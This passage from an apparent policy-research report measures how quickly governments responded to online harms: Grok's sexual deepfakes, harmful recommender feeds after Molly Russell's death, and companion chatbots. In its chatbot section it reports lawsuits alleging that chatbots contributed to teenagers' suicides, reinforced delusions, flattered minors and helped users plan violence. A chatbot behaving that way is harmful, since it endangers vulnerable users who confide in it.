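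In October Ofcom stopped examining X's duties to protect children from harmful content, at least for now. It had found that accounts that had not proved the user's age could see some of the pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed the fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom did not rule on whether the company had broken the law. The remaining questions are the ones that started the case, about illegal content such as intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

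Anyone dating these steps from a database could easily make mistakes. Digital Policy Alert labels Ofcom's opening of the case on 12 January "under deliberation" and uses "under investigation" only from 3 February, so a search for the second label would date the inquiry 22 days too late. The same timeline includes a 15 May agreement in which X made commitments to Ofcom about hate and terror content, which could be mistaken for a settlement of the Grok case. An automated search could also date the October announcement a day early. Ofcom (2026) dates it 14 October, but the web page's hidden timestamp is 11 p.m. on 13 October in universal time, which was midnight in London.

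The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, two weeks after Ofcom. It acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest of them to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the main questions are whether X properly assessed and limited the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding it.

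Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and so belonged in the reports, though X might argue that it is a separate service. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, X's own documents would be strong evidence against the company. However, X has not had to answer a published decision, and on 3 December Vergnolle wrote of the outcome as still to come.

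That was 311 days after the investigation opened. Neither that investigation nor Ofcom's case had reached a final decision when last checked, so the time to a final decision is censored for both. The two cases were last checked on different dates.

### New laws after Grok

The EU banned nudification tools before the Commission had decided whether X had broken the existing rules. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not include the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to March 2026, when the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it to its negotiating position and the European Parliament added a similar ban to its own.

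Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Parliament approved the text in June, and the Council then formally adopted it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes one of the negotiators, Michael McNamara, promising that the ban would be in force before the end of the year. The ban began to apply on 2 December, about nine months after it entered the negotiations.

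The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell or use such a system in the EU, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these tools out of their app stores, search results and other services. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* also announced draft guidelines on what the ban means, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had final guidance.

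A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban's effect.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the one it had. The dates partly support that argument, because the Commission had a legal basis for acting against X from the start. But the Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle risk, while the new ban applies directly to the tools, including those with no link to a large platform. The ban also came too late to cover the images of January 2026, so the Commission can probably still seek a penalty for them only under the older law.

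By May 2026 Britain had also passed a ban on nudification tools and a requirement for platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to Ofcom's decision on hash matching. Ofcom planned to consult by the end of the year on how to write the 48-hour rule into its codes.

In the United States, Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and in July xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for the tools or for Musk but thinks the company has a good case, because the law is so broad that it restricts protected speech. If a court agrees, Minnesota's short lag to enactment will not have led to lasting protection.

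### Days to a first act, months to a decision

After the robocall, the FCC took 18 days to issue a ruling and 249 days to fine Kramer. After the Reuters report on Grok, Indonesia took seven days to block the chatbot and Ofcom took nine to open a case, but neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had published a decision after more than nine months. A figure for "the government response" could therefore measure the time to a first action or to a final decision.

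The ranking of governments by speed also changes with the level of response being measured. Britain opened a formal case on Grok two weeks before the EU did. The United States had a federal law on sexual deepfakes before the scandal began, but its federal regulators took no part in the first two weeks of responses.

Lags for blocks and laws against sexual deepfakes range from seven days for Indonesia's block to nine years for the EU's ban. Much of that spread comes from the start date, because Indonesia's lag is counted from the Grok reports and the EU's from Cole's article. Every response in either table came at least 15 months after December 2017. Lags are days or weeks only when they are counted from a new product or scandal involving a harm that was already known.

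## Response times for recommender systems

A recommender system decides what each user of a platform sees next. It gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will react to each one, combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest scores first. *The New York Times* published a simplified version of TikTok's formula in December 2021:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

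P is the predicted probability of a reaction, E is the expected viewing time, and V is the value the company places on each. The user's actual reaction then feeds into the next predictions. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok's "For You" feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. This is harmless for cookery videos but may be harmful for videos about sadness or body image.

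Harm from a feed is usually harder to date than a fake image, which somebody made or first shared on a particular day, because the harm builds up over hundreds of posts, few of which would do much damage alone. The person harmed may also have been ill or unhappy already, and researchers still disagree about how much difference the feed makes.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), Jason Nagata and colleagues followed almost 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. In the later years of the study, children who used social media more than they usually did tended to have more depressive symptoms the following year. Symptoms did not predict later use, which counts against the idea that unhappy children simply spend more time online.

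Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression the following year, in girls or boys.

Both studies relied on children's reports of their own use and did not record what their feeds showed them, so neither tested the recommender itself. Andrew Guess and colleagues ran such a test around the 2020 US election by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Because the experiment focused on adults and their politics, it is weak evidence about depressed teenagers.

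The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. If a feed seriously harmed a small number of vulnerable children and had almost no effect on everyone else, the average for 25,000 pupils would barely change. A coroner or jury can find that a feed harmed one person without determining what feeds do on average.

Researchers cannot measure the response lag from the date of scientific agreement, because scientists still disagree. By that standard, every law on the subject would count as early. Researchers can instead start from the first public allegation, a leak of a company's own research, or an official finding. In the British case, these dates are years apart.

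### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died on 21 November 2017. Her family later found that she had been viewing material about depression, self-harm and suicide, and that platforms had suggested more of it to her. The press had reported the story by 23 January 2019, the date on a Press Association photograph in the Gibraltar Chronicle's *Instagram 'helped kill my daughter', says UK father*. Her father, Ian Russell, said that the companies' algorithms exposed young people to more and more harmful content after a single click.

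The first official reaction took four days. Leigh Day's *Family of Molly Russell calls for greater protection* (2019) describes how the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced on 27 January that he had written to six technology companies and that the government was preparing a policy paper on online harms. Neither the letter nor the planned paper created a legal duty, so neither marks the end of the lag.

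The inquest into Molly Russell's death ended on 30 September 2022. In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the senior coroner, Walker, found that algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which she had not requested. He concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, and that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". According to the Good Law Project, 2,100 of the 16,300 Instagram posts she had saved, shared or liked in the months before she died, or about one in eight, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

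Walker recommended that the government consider new legislation and an independent regulator. The recipients of his report had to reply within 56 days, saying what they would do or why they would do nothing. The official record, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), includes replies from the government department, Pinterest, Snap, Meta and Twitter.

The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, and its duties for platforms to protect children from harmful content took effect on 25 July 2025. The table gives the lag from each of the three possible start dates.

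| Response | From the death (21 November 2017) | From press coverage (23 January 2019) | From the inquest finding (30 September 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act enacted | 5 years 11 months | 4 years 9 months | 1 year 1 month |
| Children's duties in force | 7 years 8 months | 6 years 6 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Ofcom investigates TikTok (16 July 2026) | 8 years 8 months | 7 years 6 months | 3 years 10 months |

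Press coverage is the fairest of the three start dates. The lag from the death includes 14 months before the story was public. The lag from the inquest finding is the least useful, because ministers had introduced the Online Safety Bill in March 2022, six months before the inquest ended. That 13-month lag measures how long Parliament took to finish a bill it already had.

The coroner, Walker, opened an investigation on the day she died, so a researcher who counted it as a formal inquiry would record a misleading lag of zero. The investigation was a legally required inquiry into the cause of a death, and the role of algorithms emerged later.

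Ofcom sent ministers its code of practice for protecting children on 24 April 2025, three months before it came into force. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications implements Protection of Children Code of Practice* lists recommender systems among the code's subjects, along with age checks, content moderation and complaints. The day before the code took effect, Ofcom told the sites and apps where children spend most time to make their feeds safer, in *Online age checks now in force* (2025).

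Almost a year later, Ofcom began investigating whether TikTok was protecting children from harmful content. The case concerns TikTok's method of estimating age from a user's behaviour and other data, according to La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026). TikTok said it was confident that it complied. The investigation is only indirectly about ranking, but a platform must know which users are children to give them a safer feed. In October Ofcom began another investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks to children and the risks from illegal content (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026)).

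### The EU's cases against TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks, including those to minors and to mental health, and to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. The Commission is also using the Act against X over Grok. It proposed the law in December 2020, and legislating and investigating have taken up most of the time since then.

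| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Digital Services Act | 15 December 2020 | – |
| Act adopted | 19 October 2022 | 22 |
| Duties apply to TikTok, Facebook and Instagram | Late August 2023 | 10 |
| Commission opens a case against TikTok | 19 February 2024 | 6 |
| Preliminary finding on addictive design | 6 February 2026 | 24 |
| Preliminary finding on minors' accounts | 24 July 2026 | 6 |
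| Preliminary finding on the "For You" feed | 6 November 2026 | 3 |

The Commission took slightly longer to reach its first finding on TikTok's design than the EU took to pass the law. None of the three findings is final.

The Commission's February finding concerned features such as infinite scroll, which it thought could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The July finding concerned strangers being able to see children's accounts (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*). This is a privacy issue, so it isn't relevant to a researcher looking for the first finding on how TikTok ranks videos.

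The Commission's November finding concerns how TikTok ranks videos. According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to preferences that users state themselves. This would remove the playtime term from the formula above. The Commission considered TikTok's existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok disputes the findings and can reply before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

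Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok's risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but investigators found that the company had not analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place. That makes it difficult to blame the delay on ignorance of the risk. Proving that an assessment was inadequate takes longer than establishing that a chatbot makes illegal images.

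Europe's response time also depends on which evidence is chosen as the start. Amnesty International published studies in November 2023 and October 2025 of how TikTok's feed draws children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the Commission's findings closely echo this research, but Dittmer is an Amnesty researcher and so has an interest in the comparison. Counted from the first study, the case opened after three months and the finding on the feed took three years. The Act itself came about 13 months before that study, so its lag is negative. This does not mean the EU foresaw the harm, because Ian Russell had publicly described the same pattern almost two years before the Commission proposed the law.

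The Commission opened a similar case against Meta on 16 May 2024, over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children and draw them into "rabbit holes". Officials told journalists that the November finding against TikTok was their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. By then, the Meta case had been open for almost 30 months without such a finding on ranking.

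The Commission can move much faster. In April 2024 it opened a separate case over TikTok Lite, an app that had just launched in France and Spain and gave users points for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and promised to withdraw them permanently. The Commission made that promise binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case. The case concerned one new feature in two countries, and TikTok could give up that feature without changing its main product.

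### American investigations, lawsuits and verdicts

On 14 September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal research at Facebook (now Meta) about Instagram's effects on teenagers. Company researchers had written in a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the newspaper had misrepresented the research and that many teenagers in the same surveys said Instagram helped them. The documents had circulated inside the company for up to two years before the story was published.

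State governments responded first. A coalition of state attorneys general announced an investigation on 18 November 2021, 65 days after the report. They sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, two years and one month after the report, accusing the company of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the harm.

That lawsuit went to trial on 18 August 2026 (Associated Press, *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability*, 2026), and Meta settled eight days later. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that the deal covers claims by 47 states, including many that were not part of the federal suit. Meta agreed to put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during weekday school hours, and limit features such as "like" counts. The $17 billion payment equals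 about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

The Office of the Attorney General of Maryland noted in *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* that the settlement needed a judge's approval. Law360 reported in *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* that the judge approved it the day it was announced, so the lag from the newspaper report is four years and 11 months whether measured to the announcement or the approval.

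Another state, New Mexico, had already won a $375 million penalty in March 2026, when a jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. State prosecutors brought the case, so it counts as a government response, four and a half years after the newspaper report. Meta said it would appeal. If only final penalties count, the August settlement came first, because it ended the dispute.

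A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to the 20-year-old woman who had sued them. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta, which says teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", appealed in July.

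Her lawsuit was private, so it belongs with the Air Canada chatbot case in the separate category for private rulings. It may still affect what governments do. The jury accepted a causal link that researchers dispute, although only for one person. The states' settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide on causation.

Congress has been slower than the states. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, five months after the *Journal*'s report. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. The senators reintroduced the bill in May 2025, but it stalled again.

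New York and California regulated feeds directly. New York's governor signed a law in June 2024 that stops platforms from giving children an "addictive feed", meaning one ranked using data about the user, without a parent's consent. The ban takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general completes the detailed rules, so the enactment date does not show when children gain protection. California passed a similar law that September. The technology industry sued to stop it, and courts blocked the feed restrictions for months until a federal appeals court largely upheld the law in September 2025.

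### China and Australia

China was the first large country to regulate recommender systems specifically. Its rules came into force on 1 March 2022, six months after the internet regulator published a draft. They require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or minors into harmful behaviour. The lag is about four and a half years from September 2017, when the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the news app Toutiao over its recommendations. It is three years and one month from the British press coverage of January 2019, but that is a less suitable starting point for Chinese rules.

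China's rules were also meant to do more than protect teenagers. They tell companies to promote "mainstream values" and cover the algorithms that assign work to delivery riders. In November 2024 the Chinese regulator began a campaign of about three months against feeds that trap users in "information cocoons". European officials believed that their 2026 action against TikTok's feed was the first enforcement of its kind in the world, but whether it was depends on whether the Chinese campaign counts as enforcement.

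Australia's parliament passed a law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, eight days after the government introduced the bill. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, and platforms face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they fail to take reasonable steps to keep younger children off. Because it does not change how feeds rank posts for people old enough to use them, a study of responses to harmful ranking could reasonably exclude it, though it would belong in a study of responses to social media's effects on children.

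Britain announced a similar ban on 15 June 2026 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s*, 2026). The announcement did not change any company's legal duties, so it is not in the next table.

### The main dates together

Every lag in this table starts on 23 January 2019, when Molly Russell's case was in the British press.

| Response | Level | End date | Lag |
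|---|---|---|---|
| US: state attorneys general investigate Meta | Formal inquiry | 18 November 2021 | 2 years 10 months |
| China: rules on recommendation algorithms | Law in force | 1 March 2022 | 3 years 1 month |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Law enacted | 19 October 2022 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU: duties for the largest platforms | Law in force | Late August 2023 | 4 years 7 months |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Law enacted | 26 October 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
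| EU: case against TikTok | Formal inquiry | 19 February 2024 | 5 years 1 month |
| EU: case against Meta over minors | Formal inquiry | 16 May 2024 | 5 years 4 months |
| New York: limits on children's feeds | Law enacted | 20 June 2024 | 5 years 5 months |
| California: limits on children's feeds | Law enacted | 20 September 2024 | 5 years 8 months |
| Australia: minimum age of 16 | Law enacted | 10 December 2024 | 5 years 11 months |
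| UK: children's duties | Law in force | 25 July 2025 | 6 years 6 months |
| Australia: minimum age of 16 | Law in force | 10 December 2025 | 6 years 11 months |
| New Mexico: penalty against Meta | Sanction or order (Meta said it would appeal) | March 2026 | 7 years 2 months |
| US: Meta's settlement with the states | Sanction or order | 26 August 2026 | 7 years 7 months |
| US: Kids Online Safety Act | Law enacted | None by 1 January 2026 (censored) | More than 6 years 11 months |
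| EU: final decision on TikTok's feed | Sanction or order | None by 6 November 2026 (censored) | More than 7 years 9 months |
| EU: final decision on Meta's recommenders | Sanction or order | None by 6 November 2026 (censored) | More than 7 years 9 months |

The start date suits Britain best. Counting from the *Journal*'s report instead would shorten every American lag by two years and eight months. By February 2018, journalists were already reporting that YouTube's recommendations favoured extreme and misleading videos, a different harm from the same kind of software. Counting from then would add about a year to every lag in the table.

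Like the deepfake table, this one leaves out countries that had done nothing. It also omits Albania, which blocked TikTok in March 2025, about four months after a schoolboy died in a stabbing that followed a quarrel on social media. Albania's government was responding to violence among teenagers, and its response time can be counted from the day of the stabbing, while harm from a feed usually has no single start date.

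## Response times for chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted two chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The orders took days or weeks to issue, and the fines took about two years. A court has annulled one of the fines.

### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy

Replika, an app from the American company Luka, lets users design a virtual friend, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because the app did not check ages and gave children unsuitable replies. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites "recent" press reports of tests on the app but gives no dates, so the exact lag can't be calculated from it. The order came 21 days after Vice reported, on 12 January, that users were complaining of unwanted sexual messages.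 The authority's president signed it alone under an urgent procedure that requires the full board to ratify it within 30 days.

Luka blocked Italian users, added age checks and barred new users from sexual conversations. On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on certain conditions. It fined Luka €5 million on 10 April 2025, two years and two months after the order, and Luka's court challenge was pending when the Garante published its decision. This chronology comes from the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority ruled on investigation into Replika* lists the investigation as concluded on 22 June 2023, so using its date would end the case almost two years too early.

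The ChatGPT case has a firmer start date, the data breach of 20 March 2023. The Garante imposed a temporary ban ten days later, on 30 March. It suspended the ban on 11 April, subject to conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, 593 days after the breach.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Under EU data protection law, a company with a single European base answers mainly to that country's data protection authority. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then, but the court held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are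 being gamed* (2026), the judge never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The Garante therefore lost the case because of its own delay. It had opened formal penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024, only 20 days before it lost jurisdiction. A final decision within 11 months of the breach would have been in time.

The Garante reached the sanction level after 593 days, but a court later annulled the fine. A dataset should record both the lag and the date of the annulment. If only sanctions that survive a court challenge count, the harm is still a censored case.

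Other European authorities opened investigations into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, including those in Spain, France, Poland and several German states. Three years later, none had published a final decision on the launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). An average response time based on completed cases would therefore include only Italy. According to the article, the Italian ban led OpenAI within weeks to publish a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and introduce age checks.

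### Deaths and the lawsuits that revealed them

The Replika order identified risks to children a year before the death that drew American legislators' attention. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in late February 2024 (Rogers, 2026). He had long been attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October, and *The New York Times* reported the case on 23 October, almost eight months after his death.

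Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, 137 days later.

Harm in a private conversation can stay hidden much longer than harm from a deepfake. Abraham and colleagues found a median reporting delay of one day for deepfake incidents after 2021. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, before Setzer, but her family did not sue Character.AI until September 2025. Police found the conversations when they examined her phone, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), so officials presumably had them before the public did.

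Because of these reporting delays, the choice of start date is important. The table shows how long three American responses took, counted both from each boy's death and from the lawsuit that made the death widely known. For Setzer, the lawsuit column starts from the newspaper report of 23 October 2024.

| Response | Setzer's death | Setzer lawsuit | Raine's death | Raine lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
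| New York's first companion chatbot law enacted (9 May 2025) | 1 year 2 months | 198 days | 28 days | −109 days |
| Federal Trade Commission orders companies to supply information (11 September 2025) | 1 year 6 months | 323 days | 153 days | 16 days |
| California's SB 243 enacted (13 October 2025) | 1 year 7 months | 355 days | 185 days | 48 days |

Counting from the lawsuits measures government speed more fairly than counting from the deaths, because the deaths became widely known when the lawsuits were filed. New York's law came 28 days after Raine's death by coincidence. The 48 days between the Raine lawsuit and SB 243 are also misleading, because the bill had been before the California legislature since January 2025. Pluribus News reported that a New York bill on companion chatbots appeared the same month. Setzer's case could have prompted both bills, but Raine died after they were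 introduced.

The trade commission's 16 days are also hard to interpret, because the commission may have been reacting to Meta as much as to OpenAI. On 14 August 2025, 12 days before the Raines sued, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The report prompted senators of both parties to write to Meta, according to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*. The commission then ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The orders were compulsory, so they count as a formal inquiry, but a weak one, since they were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

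Before Setzer died, another family had linked a death to a chatbot. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot about climate change. Counting from that report would add about a year and seven months to every lag in the Setzer lawsuit column.

It is still disputed whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. Character.AI and Google settled several families' claims in January 2026, including those over Setzer and Peralta, so no court ruled on causation in those cases. By September, NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots. The private suits among them are not government responses, so they do not end the response lag.

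### State laws and state lawsuits

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to software, and to direct anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's SB 243, which followed on 1 January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections for children, such as blocking sexual content and prompting them to take breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

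New York and California passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and other states soon followed. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists 12 states with such laws by 1 September 2026, so ten states joined them that year. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures in 2026. Some states considered several bills, so this count is higher than the number of states that considered legislation.

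Counts of chatbot laws need checking. In June 2026, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reported that 12 states had enacted companion chatbot laws that year, but it named only 11, including California and New York. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) named the same 11 and correctly treated Hawaii's bill as pending.

Most of the new laws are not yet in force. Hawaii's had taken effect by September, but the other nine states' laws start in 2027. Oregon and Washington, for example, enacted their laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

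New York and California have since passed second, stricter laws. On 28 October 2026 New York's governor signed a ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature in companion chatbots for under-18s, such as flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The ban applies from 1 January 2027, about two months after it was signed, and providers will also have to check users' ages by several methods (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). California's September law requires developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. The measured delay depends on whether a state is counted as responding when it first required reminders or when it first restricted the product's design. For New York, the two dates are almost 18 months apart.

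State attorneys general could act sooner because they could use existing consumer protection and privacy laws. Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI and other companies on 12 December 2024, 50 days after the report on Setzer and a few days after two Texas families also sued. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's privacy and deceptive practices laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

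In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to copy that lawsuit and legislators to use it to identify problems to ban. On 14 October, eight more states sued the company in their own courts, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts them with the 42 attorneys general who took legal action against Meta in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had age-specific protections that many competitors lacked. These cases count as formal inquiries until they end in a judgment or settlement.

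Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, introduced a bill the next month to bar AI companions for minors. In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits and change privacy settings. Neither bill had become law by the end of October 2026. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that legislators are already moving too fast.

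### Exemptions and Google's part in the bills

A law passed soon after a harm may still leave out the product that people worry about. In an investigation focused on Google, NPR reported that technology companies had contributed heavily to many of the state bills, and that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with Oregon's law in March 2026. They had a similar structure, but with these changes:

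- All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could cover those of Google and Meta.
- They limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company has to treat a user as a child. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in drafting. A vice president of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google as a member, had not seen any model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". He objected to the rules on identifying children because they could force companies to collect more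 personal data. In its policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google supports a federal law requiring disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and a procedure for questions about self-harm.

Publicly supporting a bill and suggesting edits to it are ordinary lobbying, and similar wording in several states' bills is only indirect evidence of a common author. Tech Oversight goes further in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* and attributes Colorado's bill to Google's lobbyists, but the group campaigns against large technology companies.

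Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho later passed chatbot laws. Nebraska did so through a different bill, and Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill. Colorado's governor signed its bill just over two and a half years after Peralta's death, according to CBS News, and roughly eight months after her family sued. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, had asked legislators to act but considers the law too weak and too protective of AI companies.

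If a state's law exempts a chatbot, the law's enactment date cannot mark the end of the lag for harm from that chatbot. A researcher would have to check each product against each law's definitions, and the lag for the most popular chatbots may be longer than the enactment dates suggest.

### Europe, Britain and Australia

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, and that duty took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers one of the problems that American states later addressed, but it was adopted before Setzer's case became public, so it cannot have been a response to that case.

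In Britain, Ofcom published an open letter on 8 November 2024, 16 days after the report on Setzer, explaining how the Online Safety Act applied to chatbots. The letter mentioned his death, but it was guidance on existing duties, not a formal response. The Act was written for search engines and services where users share content with one another, so a chatbot that only talks to its user can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to close that gap.

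Australia acted through industry codes, which companies draft and the online safety regulator, eSafety, can make enforceable. On 9 September 2025 eSafety registered codes that require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual and self-harm content. The codes took effect six months later. In October 2025 eSafety also sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, asking how they protected children.

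### What companies changed first

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the Raines sued and before any state's companion chatbot law took effect. Character.AI had given under-18s a separate version of its model by early 2025. It removed open-ended chat for them in November 2025, as a spokesperson confirmed in Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*.

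Character.AI's change came about 13 months after the Setzer lawsuit and a month before SB 243 took effect. It went further than SB 243, which lets children keep using companion chatbots with safeguards. If the change worked, it ended some children's exposure earlier and more completely than the law would have. But readers cannot tell from an announcement how many children gave a false age or moved to another chatbot.

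The evidence that OpenAI's changes work is weaker still. Parental controls help only if parents know about the account and turn the controls on. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards, and eight states sued two months later. Their complaints may concern conversations from before the changes, so the lawsuits do not prove that the changes failed.

One company's change also doesn't protect another company's users. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, and his family sued Google in March 2026 over his conversations with its Gemini chatbot. Google responded that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline several times, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). Parental controls and most of the new protections in state law would not have applied to him because he was an adult.

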